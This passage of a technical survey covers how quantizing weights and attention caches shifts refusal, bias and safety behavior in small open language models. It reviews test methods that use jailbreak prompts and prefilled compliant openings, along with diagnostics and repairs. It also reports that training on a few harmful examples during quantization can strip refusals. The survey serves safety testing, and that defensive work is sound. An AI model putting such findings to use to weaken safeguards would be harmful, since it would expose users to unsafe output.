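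Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantization and temperature make each other worse. Their index of compounding ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, mostly below the level at which the two effects would add up. Higher temperature was the larger risk because it made vulnerable models inconsistent. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average rate of harmful answers changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect without quantization, with the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B's safety labels rising from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

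### What could explain the disagreement

The choice of model explains some of it. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest. Their results for two models on 1,067 difficult safety questions show how completely the order can change. The table gives the share of safe answers:

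| Copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK, which leaves some important weights unquantized, produced the safest copy of Llama but the least safe copy of Mistral. Using fewer bits did not always make a copy less safe. Llama's 2-bit AQLM copy was safer than its 4-bit QuIP# copy.

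Studies can also reach different results for the same model. Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, while Kaya found a 4-bit copy equivalent to the original within 5 points. Kaya used a different 4-bit format, which could explain some of the gap. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared formats within one study by giving 300 harmful requests to Qwen3-4B and its quantized copies. The original complied with 14.7% of them, an AWQ copy with 11.0% and a different 4-bit copy (INT4) with 19.0%. The AWQ result differs from the original by 11 requests and the INT4 result by 13, so chance could explain part of each difference.

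The difference in software is a more likely confound. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp through Ollama (a program for downloading and running models), the AWQ copies in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies in AutoGPTQ. Each model has only one baseline, which can match the software of at most one format. For the other formats, the software changed along with the weights, and the chat template may have changed too.

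The quality scores of Llama 3.2 1B also suggest that something besides rounding changed. Rounding discards information, so it would be odd for two rounding methods to improve a model by 8.3 and 8.5 points. A different template or stopping rule could produce such a gain and also weaken refusals. Running the 16-bit weights in the same software as each 4-bit copy would test this explanation. Until someone does, the drops of 55 to 68 points are a serious warning about those set-ups, but they do not measure the effect of 4-bit weights alone.

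The studies also measure different things. Kadadekar counted refusals and Prasad and Pal counted harmful answers, so a copy that rambles instead of refusing would look worse in Kadadekar's test. Incoherent replies can also distort a count of harmful answers. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to INT4, its harmful compliance rate rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of replies that failed a check for repeated phrases also rose, from 3% to 42%. The judge may have counted some of these repetitive replies as compliance.

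The measured change in safety also depends on how the tester samples and counts replies. *Q-resafe* (2025), which reports safety losses in quantized models, generated 49 replies per request in some of its tests, with varied sampling settings. Suppose a tester counts a request as failed if any of 49 independent replies is harmful. If quantization raises the chance that each reply is harmful from 1% to 2%, the failure rate rises from 39% to 63%. With one reply per request, it would rise only from 1% to 2%.

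The choice of judge explains less of the disagreement. Kadadekar's table measures refusals separately from the judge's labels, apparently with a rule that searches for refusal phrases. On the judge's labels, the largest changes were still 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so the large drops are not just changes of wording. The smaller drops are less certain. No Q3_K_S copy moved by more than 8.2 points on the judge's labels, so Llama 3.2 1B's Q3_K_S copy would not have met the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine rows changed category, but no person checked the labels.

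Because of these differences, a method's name does not predict how refusals will change. Prasad and Pal's results suggest a modest shift when the original model refuses reliably, but Kadadekar's give reason to test the quantized copy anyway.

### Why a quality score can't replace a safety test

Many teams check a quantized copy's quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks doubtful. All nine copies in Kadadekar's table would have passed this check without a safety test. The quality score didn't reveal the drops in safety, whether the weights or the software caused them.

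Kadadekar also calculated correlations between quality and safety measures across each model's formats. In all 36 pairings of measures, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign in only about 3% of pairings, so the mixed signs don't show that better quality harms safety in some models. But a quality score could replace a safety test only if the two had a dependable positive relationship, and there was none in this sample.

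Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, has the same weakness. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the KV cache (the stored attention values for earlier tokens) but not the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

A multiple-choice safety test can fail to show whether a model answers open-ended questions safely. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Human raters judged 37.0% of its open-ended answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. On SafetyBench, which is multiple-choice, both versions scored 73.9%. The altered model could still recognize the safe option, but it acted on that knowledge less often.

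Quantization can also reduce capability much more in one test format than in another. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.4% lower than the original on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 23.0% lower on HealthBench, which tests written answers to health questions. A quantized copy of Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% lower on HealthBench overall but 26.8% lower on its emergency cases.

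The tester should run both quality and safety tests on a quantized copy, because a copy can score well on quality even if its safety behavior has changed. A poor quality score is still a good reason to reject the copy.

### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper way to decide which copies need a full safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) compares how the original and the copy word their refusals, using four features:

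- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread evenly over many of them
- the average length of a refusal.

For each feature *i*, the index takes the size of the change from the original, Δ*f*ᵢ, and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the result *φ*ᵢ. The score is then

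RTSI = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄,

where each weight *w*ᵢ is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with the loss of refusals. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43.

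The screen flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and placed 23 of the 45 quantized copies in the low-risk group. It did equally well when Kadadekar left out each copy in turn and recalculated the screen's weights from the other 44. But those 44 include other copies of the same model, and Kadadekar had already chosen the features and cutoffs using all the data. Flagging all ten cases is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

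Safety-testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K file is a much simpler rule that does about as well as the index on the same data. It would catch all ten flagged copies and leave 22 in the low-risk group, one fewer than the index does. This rule was also chosen after seeing the results, so it is no better validated. But it suggests that the index may reflect little more than which formats did badly in this study.

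Nobody has validated the index on outside data. Kadadekar looked for a public collection of full refusals from several quantized copies of one model and found none. The nearest substitute was a comparison of two different models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, on 100 jailbreak prompts. Llama refused 79 times, always with the same opening, and Vicuna never refused. The formula gave a score of 0.0, the lowest possible risk, because Vicuna had no refusals whose wording it could measure. A tester who read only the score would have approved the less safe model. However, the software marked the features as missing, and Kadadekar treated the case as having insufficient data.

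The screen also saves little. It needs replies to harmful prompts from both the original and the copy, and after collecting those, the tester only has to label them. Relabeling 11,470 replies cost Kadadekar about $25. A large change in refusal wording is a useful reason to investigate a copy further, but a copy with only a small change should still get a safety test.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

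A copy can also keep refusing harmful requests but get worse in ways that a refusal test doesn't cover. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked models to continue 160 article openings that each stated a stereotype, and sampled five answers to each. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled each answer, mainly by whether it rebutted the stereotype (challenged, corrected or declined it) or endorsed it.

At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and endorsed it in 7.7%. Gemma 4 31B rebutted it in 63.4% and endorsed it in 28.2%. The table shows how many points each compressed model gained or lost relative to its own full-precision original:

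| Copy and nominal precision | Measured bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4-bit | 5.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen, 3-bit | 4.3 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma, 3-bit | 4.0 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, 2-bit | 2.8 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, 1.75-bit | 2.3 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, 2-bit | 2.2 | −27.6 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B, 1-bit | 1.1 | −28.4 | +20.4 |

Every copy that stored at least 4 bits per weight rebutted stereotypes about as often as its original, but those at 2.8 bits or below all did so much less often. Ferrara tested no copies between 2.8 and 4 bits, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

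Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that the company Prism ML trained from Qwen3.6-27B, is the clearest case of a failure that a refusal test would miss. It still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, but it endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its article continuations. Gemma's 2-bit copy refused harmful requests 5.7 percentage points less often, which is a warning sign but a much smaller change than its loss of rebuttals. It chose the unbiased option on every question of a multiple-choice bias test.

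The two most compressed Qwen copies lost their rebuttals for a different reason. In 26% and 53% of cases, they repeated the opening and stopped. Claude labeled some of these repetitions as endorsements until Ferrara added a rule that sets them aside. Without such a rule, a judge can count text that the benchmark supplied as the copy's endorsement.

The size of Gemma's change depends on the judge. Gemini and Claude labeled the same answers, but Gemma's endorsements rose 5.0 points by Gemini's labels and 16.9 by Claude's. For Bonsai, the two judges found similar rises of 17.4 and 20.4. One person checked 80 answers and agreed closely with Claude on how often the models endorsed stereotypes, but found fewer rebuttals than either judge did.

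### Larger models and models trained at low precision

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, most with 1 to 8 billion weights. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 billion or 70 billion weights, or to the strongest models.

The few results on larger models are somewhat encouraging. *MOMAT* (2026) reduced two sizes of Llama 2 to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes). On two sets of harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate of the 7-billion-weight model rose by 4.4 and 3.0 points, while that of the 13-billion-weight model fell by 0.7 and 2.0. The paper suggests that larger models have more spare capacity to absorb the errors, but two models are too few to establish this. Ferrara's models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, were also stable down to 4 bits, but that test measured stereotypes, with refusals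 only as a control, and included no small models for comparison.

Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but they compressed the KV cache instead of the weights. Across eleven models, the precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between families, and no bit width was safe for all of them. A second paper with the same main title, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), gives refusal rates on 320 harmful requests. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of them at 16 bits, 71.6% at 3 bits and 13.4% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits. At 4 bits its rate was almost unchanged, at 49.7%, but the model complied with 13.3% of the requests it had originally refused.

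None of these studies measured how 4-bit quantization affects refusals in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Someone who runs such a model can use the small-model results to decide what to check, but not to estimate how much its refusals are likely to shift.

When a developer trains and tests a model at low precision, users get the weights that were tested. But if another company retrains an existing model at low precision, as Prism ML did with Bonsai, the retraining can change behavior in ways that rounding would not. Ferrara reports that only a small fraction of Bonsai's 1-bit weights match what directly rounding Qwen's weights would have produced. Two of the methods that Kharinaev and colleagues tested also involve training at low precision. The resulting models did particularly badly on safety, sometimes worse than deliberately uncensored models, possibly because the new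 training overwrote some of the old safety training. Testers should give a retrained model a full safety evaluation, as they would a new model.

### Identifying the file and checking that it works

Before testing safety, the tester should find out exactly which file the product will use. The format's name isn't enough. Ferrara's "3-bit" copies, for example, store 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, because llama.cpp keeps some parts of a model at higher precision.

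Two files with the same name can also behave very differently. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and found that the Q2_K file in Ollama's official library solved none of 164 programming tasks. Q2_K files that Patodiya made from the same original weights, but with calibration data, solved between 106 and 113.

Patodiya tested all 305 eligible files in 15 model lines of that library and found seven that barely worked or did not work at all. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion weights. The 305 files included 48 such copies, so about one in seven of those failed. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, without calibration, and got exactly the same quantized weights each time, so the files were not corrupted. An earlier version of the study had called them defective because it compared them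 with calibrated files from another source. A checksum would not catch these failures, because it only confirms that a download matches what the publisher uploaded.

With the uncalibrated recipe, the 1.5-billion-weight version of the same coding model still worked at the quantization levels where the 3-billion-weight version collapsed, so each combination of model and recipe needs its own test.

Some broken copies still write fluently. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the library's Q3_K_M file produced a polite introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what it does, but no working code. Patodiya did not test safety, but a file like this could easily get a very low harmful compliance rate, because it can't give useful help with anything.

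A working file can also seem broken if the software formats its prompts wrongly. Two community copies of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B came without a chat template, so Ollama applied a generic one. The copies solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the correct one.

Patodiya's check for such problems takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card. It consists of 15 programming tasks that every healthy copy solved in an earlier test, and it flags any file that solves fewer than nine. Patodiya tried further tasks on 66 of the files that passed, and all 66 files worked. The check detects only near-total failure, though. One 2-bit copy solved 13 of the 15 easy tasks but only 10 of 49 others, while a 4-bit copy of the same model solved 28 of those 49. For a product that doesn't write code, the tester can choose 15 ordinary requests that the original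 model always handles well.

The tester's record of the configuration should also include the file's measured bits per weight and any calibration data.

### Comparing the copy with the original

If the file works, the tester should run it and the original model in the same software, with the same chat template and settings. Kadadekar's results would be much easier to interpret with a baseline in each program.

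The comparison needs at least three sets of prompts:

- Harmful requests, including the kinds of harm that matter most for the product, with the margins and sample sizes from the previous section.
- Harmless requests, to find out whether the copy refuses more of them or answers them worse. In the tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B followed explicit instructions nearly as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%), but its success rate on real users' often vague requests fell from 66.0% to 57.7%.
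- Open-ended tasks in which the model could cause harm without receiving an obviously harmful request. The same INT4 copy went along with 53.7% of requests that called for deception, compared with 42.7% for the original.

The prompts should also cover the languages the product's users speak. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) studied quantized models in several languages, and Ferrara cites its finding that quantization harmed fairness most in languages other than English.

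The judge needs a separate label for unusable replies. The human raters in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues had one. For a 2-bit QuIP# copy of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

Their Llama without refusals is also a good model for checking that a test can detect a loss of safety. A model judge rated 63.3% of its answers to the difficult questions as safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. On an easier set the gap was only about 10 points, so the smaller shifts that quantization usually causes would be harder to detect with that set.

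If the product will sample its replies, the tester should also sample several replies to each prompt at the product's temperature and compare how often their labels disagree for the copy and for the original. A copy could match the original's average and still be less consistent on the most important prompts.

If the copy fails, the simplest remedy is often to try a higher-precision file, which needs the same tests. If it passes, the result applies only to that file running in that software. If the publisher later replaces the file under the same name, the checksum will change, and the new file will need to be tested too.

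## Finding why a quantized copy changed, and repairing it

When a quantized copy fails its safety test, the remedy depends on the cause. The model's refusals may be so fragile that any small change to the weights would weaken them, in which case another format would probably fail too. Or that copy's particular rounding errors may be the cause, in which case a copy that rounds differently might pass. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations in the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

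### How much an 8-bit copy changes

Kaya first measured how many labels change when quantization does almost no damage. An 8-bit copy predicts text about as well as the original, so Kaya used it as the null comparison. Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. These openings came from a version of the same model without its refusals.

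| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Labels changed at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits, in points | Labels changed at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies reworded most replies and changed up to a tenth of the labels, but none of their shifts in rate was distinguishable from zero. At 4 bits, Llama's copy changed as many labels as Qwen2.5's, but its rate didn't change. Sampling alone changes about as many labels. Two sampled runs of the unquantized Llama disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, and a run of the unquantized model disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. A tester who tried to explain each changed label would mostly be studying noise, so it makes sense to look for a cause only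 when the rate has shifted by more than the null.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Only Qwen2.5-3B met that standard in this test. Its 4-bit copy continued 24.2% of the supplied openings into harmful content, compared with 18.0% for the original. The direction of this shift is more certain than its size. The increase was 6.2 points by the main judge's labels, 11.0 by a second judge's, and 19.4 by Kaya's own blind labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the last. Replies stopped at 128 tokens, and the main judge often missed harmful ones that were cut off just as the harmful part began.

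In the other test, the models received jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the first word. On 400 prompts that Kaya had held out, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points. At 8 bits, compliance fell by only 1.3 points. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it was not better at recognizing harm. The fall in compliance disappeared when Kaya started each reply with "Sure, here is", so it depended on how the model began its own replies.

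Qwen3-4B shows why a tester should confirm a failure before trying to explain it. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

General loss of ability doesn't explain the two confirmed shifts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict text, yet it had the largest shift.

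### Separating the pattern of the error from its size

Kaya calculated the rounding error of each weight in the 4-bit copies and built full-precision models with altered versions of these errors. In the earlier example of four weights, rounding produced errors of +0.03, +0.02, +0.07 and 0.00. The controls would change those weights as follows:

| Control | Errors added to the four weights | What it keeps from the real errors |
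|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +0.07, 0.00, +0.03, +0.02 | The same values, in different places |
| Random | −0.05, +0.04, +0.01, −0.045 | Only the overall size |
| Reversed | −0.03, −0.02, −0.07, 0.00 | The size and pattern, with opposite signs |
| Halved | +0.015, +0.01, +0.035, 0.00 | The pattern and signs, at half the size |

"Overall size" here is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

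If only the size mattered, shuffled and random errors would shift a model about as far as the real ones, and in the same direction. If the pattern mattered, they would have no consistent effect, reversed errors would push the model the other way, and a larger dose of the real errors would push it further. These are the measured shifts, in points:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied openings | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
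|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors added to the full-precision weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The second row, a check on the method, shows that the errors, not the low-precision arithmetic, account for nearly all of both shifts.

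The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 in Llama, and the real copies differed clearly from these averages. Reversing the errors moved each model in the opposite direction. Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but both fit the steady progression from reversed to doubled errors. The pattern of the errors determines which direction a model moves, and their size affects how far.

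The evidence is cleaner for Qwen2.5 than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so some of its change may not depend on exactly where each error falls. One random version raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, so a single arbitrary disturbance can cause a sizable shift. Six versions per model give only a rough idea of how widely such shifts vary.

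The halved errors in Llama cut compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed how well the model predicted text, so a perplexity check would probably have missed them.

In a larger model, random noise did consistently weaken refusals. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added noise to Llama 3 8B at three strengths, and its harmful compliance rate rose from 10.7% to between 14.7% and 16.7%. But they did not match the noise to the rounding errors, and it did more general damage than rounding did. Even the weakest noise raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4, while 4-bit weights raised it only to 9.0. Yet the 4-bit weights increased harmful compliance more than the weakest noise did on all three of the study's measures. Both studies therefore suggest that rounding errors can affect refusals in a way that general damage does not predict. Their results differ on whether random errors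 cancel out, perhaps because small errors can move a model either way while large ones reduce refusals.

### Trying another format

If the pattern of the errors determines the shift, the cheapest repair is to round the weights differently. Kaya tested this in the same two cases:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B shift | Llama-3.2-3B shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
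| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Unusable copy | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

MXFP4 removed Qwen2.5's shift but made Llama's larger, while AWQ removed Llama's shift but left most of Qwen2.5's. Q4_K_M showed no significant shift in either model, which agrees with Kadadekar's 51-row comparison, where no Q4_K_M copy moved by more than 3 points on the judge's labels. Q4_K_M's extra bits alone don't explain its result, because Qwen2.5 still shifted by 4.1 points when Kaya made the default format finer, with one scale for every 32 weights instead of 64, which also used 5.00 bits.

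Comparing a format's errors with those of a copy that failed also does not reliably predict the format's effect. MXFP4's errors in Llama were almost unrelated to the default format's (a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation), yet both formats made Llama less compliant. Kaya found nothing that predicts which copies shift, and advises using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit copy with its original.

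### The refusal direction

Another way to look for the cause is to examine the model's activations. Researchers average the activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along it makes refusal more or less likely.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this direction in compressed copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the 8-bit and AWQ copies, it came from the same layer and token position as in the original. It still controlled refusal in compressed models, since removing it made them comply with harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, usually moved the direction to a different position or layer.

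However, a copy can keep the direction and still lose its refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the original and quantized directions in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those whose refusal rate fell by more than 50 points. Checking only whether the direction survived would therefore have missed these drops.

The direction might stay the same while the model's activity moves less far along it. Kaya also measured this movement, and across all the versions of each model, its correlation with behavior was weak in Llama and not significant in Qwen2.5. When Qwen2.5's 4-bit copy continued the supplied openings, its activity moved 0.80 units away from refusal. It moved further, by 1.42 units, on the jailbreak prompts, where compliance did not change significantly. In Llama, the doubled errors reduced compliance the most, even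 though they moved the activity away from refusal.

Kadadekar also examined individual neurons, choosing the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization errors were 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others. This could help explain why refusals are vulnerable, but the errors in these neurons were also larger in the safe copies, so the measure did not identify the dangerous copies.

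These probes may still help to describe a failure that a behavioral test has already found. A copy may have stopped recognizing that a request is dangerous, or it may recognize the danger and answer anyway, and the reply alone does not show which. *Silent Alarm* proposes distinguishing these cases by finding which words a model is closest to expressing just before it replies and counting those related to risk and refusal. The method then compares the counts for dangerous prompts with those for harmless prompts that sound alarming. The score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means the model does not separate them. If a quantized copy keeps the original's score but refuses less, it probably still recognizes the danger but acts on it less often.

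### Damage to the chat format

Some copies behave badly because they write the user's turns as well as their own. On 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B wrote an invented user message into 10.5% of its replies. None of the other copies that Kaya checked did this. The rate was still 8.5% after Kaya converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit numbers, so the problem came from the weights and not from the software that runs them.

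This was also the copy that showed no shift on the supplied openings, so a damaged format and weaker refusals can occur separately. Kaya cites Park, Kim and Lee (2026), who wrote compliant openings into the assistant's turn in GGUF copies. At 2 bits, failures were concentrated in the smallest models.

A general breakdown can also look like a change in safety. When Al Hakim and colleagues tested a copy of Gemma 7B made with a method called SmoothQuant, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero, but the share of safe answers also fell from 92.9% to zero, because 99.8% of the replies were invalid. Safety training would be the wrong repair for such a copy. The tester should read some raw replies, including the markers that separate the turns, before choosing a repair.

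### Quantized attention caches

A serving program can also quantize the attention cache (KV cache), which holds a key and a value (two lists of numbers) for every earlier token. Checking only the model file would not reveal this. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the resulting loss of refusals to how the cached numbers share a scale. Their fuller account, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, uses the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

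Each position in a key or value is called a channel, and a few channels have a much wider range than the rest. Suppose one channel spans 30 units and another, which helps signal refusal, spans 3. Four bits give 15 steps between the lowest and highest values. If both channels share a scale, each step is 2 units, and the refusal channel can take only two or three distinct values. If the refusal channel has its own scale, each step is 0.2 units and most of the signal survives.

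To find out whether this is the problem, Xu and colleagues quantize one layer at a time and pick the layer that loses the most refusals. They then calculate

per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale).

In Mistral 7B, quantizing layer 3 with a shared scale lost 34.2% of refusals. Separate scales cut the loss to about 8%, a 77% reduction. A large reduction suggests repairing the model by giving small groups of channels their own scale. A small reduction suggests that refusal depends on the wide channels themselves, and that keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits would work better. The method also counts the sensitive layers, because repairing one layer does little if the damage is spread over many.

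The table shows the share of the original refusals that each model lost on 520 harmful requests:

| Model and cache precision | No repair | First two layers kept at 16 bits | Separate scale for every 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

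Qwen and Gemma regained nearly all of their refusals with the right repair but few with the wrong one. Protecting Qwen's first two layers increases cache memory by about 7%, and using separate scales increases it by about 3%. The diagnosis takes around 35 minutes on a GPU.

The reduction score is less decisive than these results suggest. Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 9B have similar scores, 54.5% and 50.0%, but the recommended repair is layer protection for Qwen and separate scales for Yi. Separate scales should fail completely below 30%, but no model scored that low, so that prediction was not tested. In one diagnostic test on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 70%, separate scales increased the share of refusals lost from about 47% to 69%. A tester should therefore try both repairs and measure the refusals, using the score only to decide which to try first.

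The measure also counts only refusals that became compliance, without subtracting changes in the other direction, so a small value could reflect ordinary flips both ways. Losses of 90% are far too large to explain this way.

The problem also occurs in vLLM, a common inference engine. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals when vLLM stored the cache in one 8-bit format (fp8_e5m2), and 7.1% with a more precise one (fp8_e4m3). Calling a cache "8-bit" is therefore not specific enough, and Kaya's reassuring results for 8-bit weights do not apply to caches.

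Xu and colleagues found a measurement that often points to a successful repair, whereas Kaya found none that predicts a shift. These results are compatible because the two studies examined different kinds of errors. Xu and colleagues studied errors in the cache, which change with every prompt, and many were large enough to eliminate most refusals. Kaya studied fixed errors in the weights, which moved rates by about 10 points at most in the default format. In both studies, perplexity was a poor warning sign.

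### Repairing the weights

If a different format is not an option, several methods change the weights or how the software rounds them.

The cause may be the data used to make the copy. *Q-resafe* tested quantization methods that also train the model on a small set of examples. Llama 2 7B originally complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with AQLM, it complied with 18.5% if the ten training examples were harmless and 77.4% if they were harmful. With QLoRA, the figures were 42.3% and 85.3%. These methods adjust the model to the examples, so the results don't show that harmful calibration text would do as much damage in GPTQ or AWQ. But if a copy comes from an unknown source, rebuilding it with known data may fix at least part of the problem.

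Q-resafe's own repair retrains the copy to imitate the original:

1. Send the same prompts to the original model and the quantized copy.
2. Mark the original's reply as the better one in each pair.
3. Estimate how much each weight matters for safety, from its value and how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's predictions.
4. Train the copy to prefer the better replies, updating only the most important weights and keeping the result in the low-precision format.

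On a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, this reduced the harmful compliance rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU hours. The repair updated 60% of the weights, so it was less selective than the description suggests. When only the top 20% were updated, the rate was 13.9%. On a QLoRA copy, ordinary preference training without the selection reached the same 2.4% as the selective method but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so the selection seems mainly to save time. The method always treats the original's reply as better, so it should also undo a change like Llama-3.2-3B's, in which the copy became more cautious. That is useful if the aim is to match the original, but not if the original was unsafe.

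Another option is to protect the important weights from the start. For AWQ copies, Q-resafe keeps these weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, with no retraining. At a temperature of 0.95, the original Llama 2 7B complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the AWQ copy with 37.1% and the protected copy with 30.6%. Elsewhere the paper compares AWQ's worst result, 42.4%, with the original's 0.3%. This greatly exaggerates the damage, because the 42.4% came from altered sampling settings, under which the original scored 25.1%. Al Hakim and colleagues use the same idea to preserve weights that matter for fairness as well as safety.

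Someone who has the original weights can instead train them further before quantization. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of extra safety training, which reduced the 4-bit copy's harmful compliance rate from 21.0% to 9.0%. They then added a few steps that each test a small random change to the weights and its opposite, then move the weights toward whichever better preserves the safe replies. This favors weights whose refusals survive small changes, and it reduced the rate to 6.7%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training, which also raised the full-precision model's perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

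Despite its similar name, *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. It uses quantization to repair a model that lost its refusals during fine-tuning. For each layer, the method trains a simple classifier to separate the original model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It then chooses quantization settings that move the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful requests clearly back to the harmful side, while keeping those on harmless requests close to what they were. Llama 2 7B's harmful score was 40.4% after fine-tuning on data with 5% malicious examples, and 7.9% after this treatment at 8 bits. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%, but that measure would not reveal over-refusal. The result shows that quantization can be used to change safety behavior deliberately, but not that the method would repair damage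 caused by quantization itself.

### Testing the repaired copy

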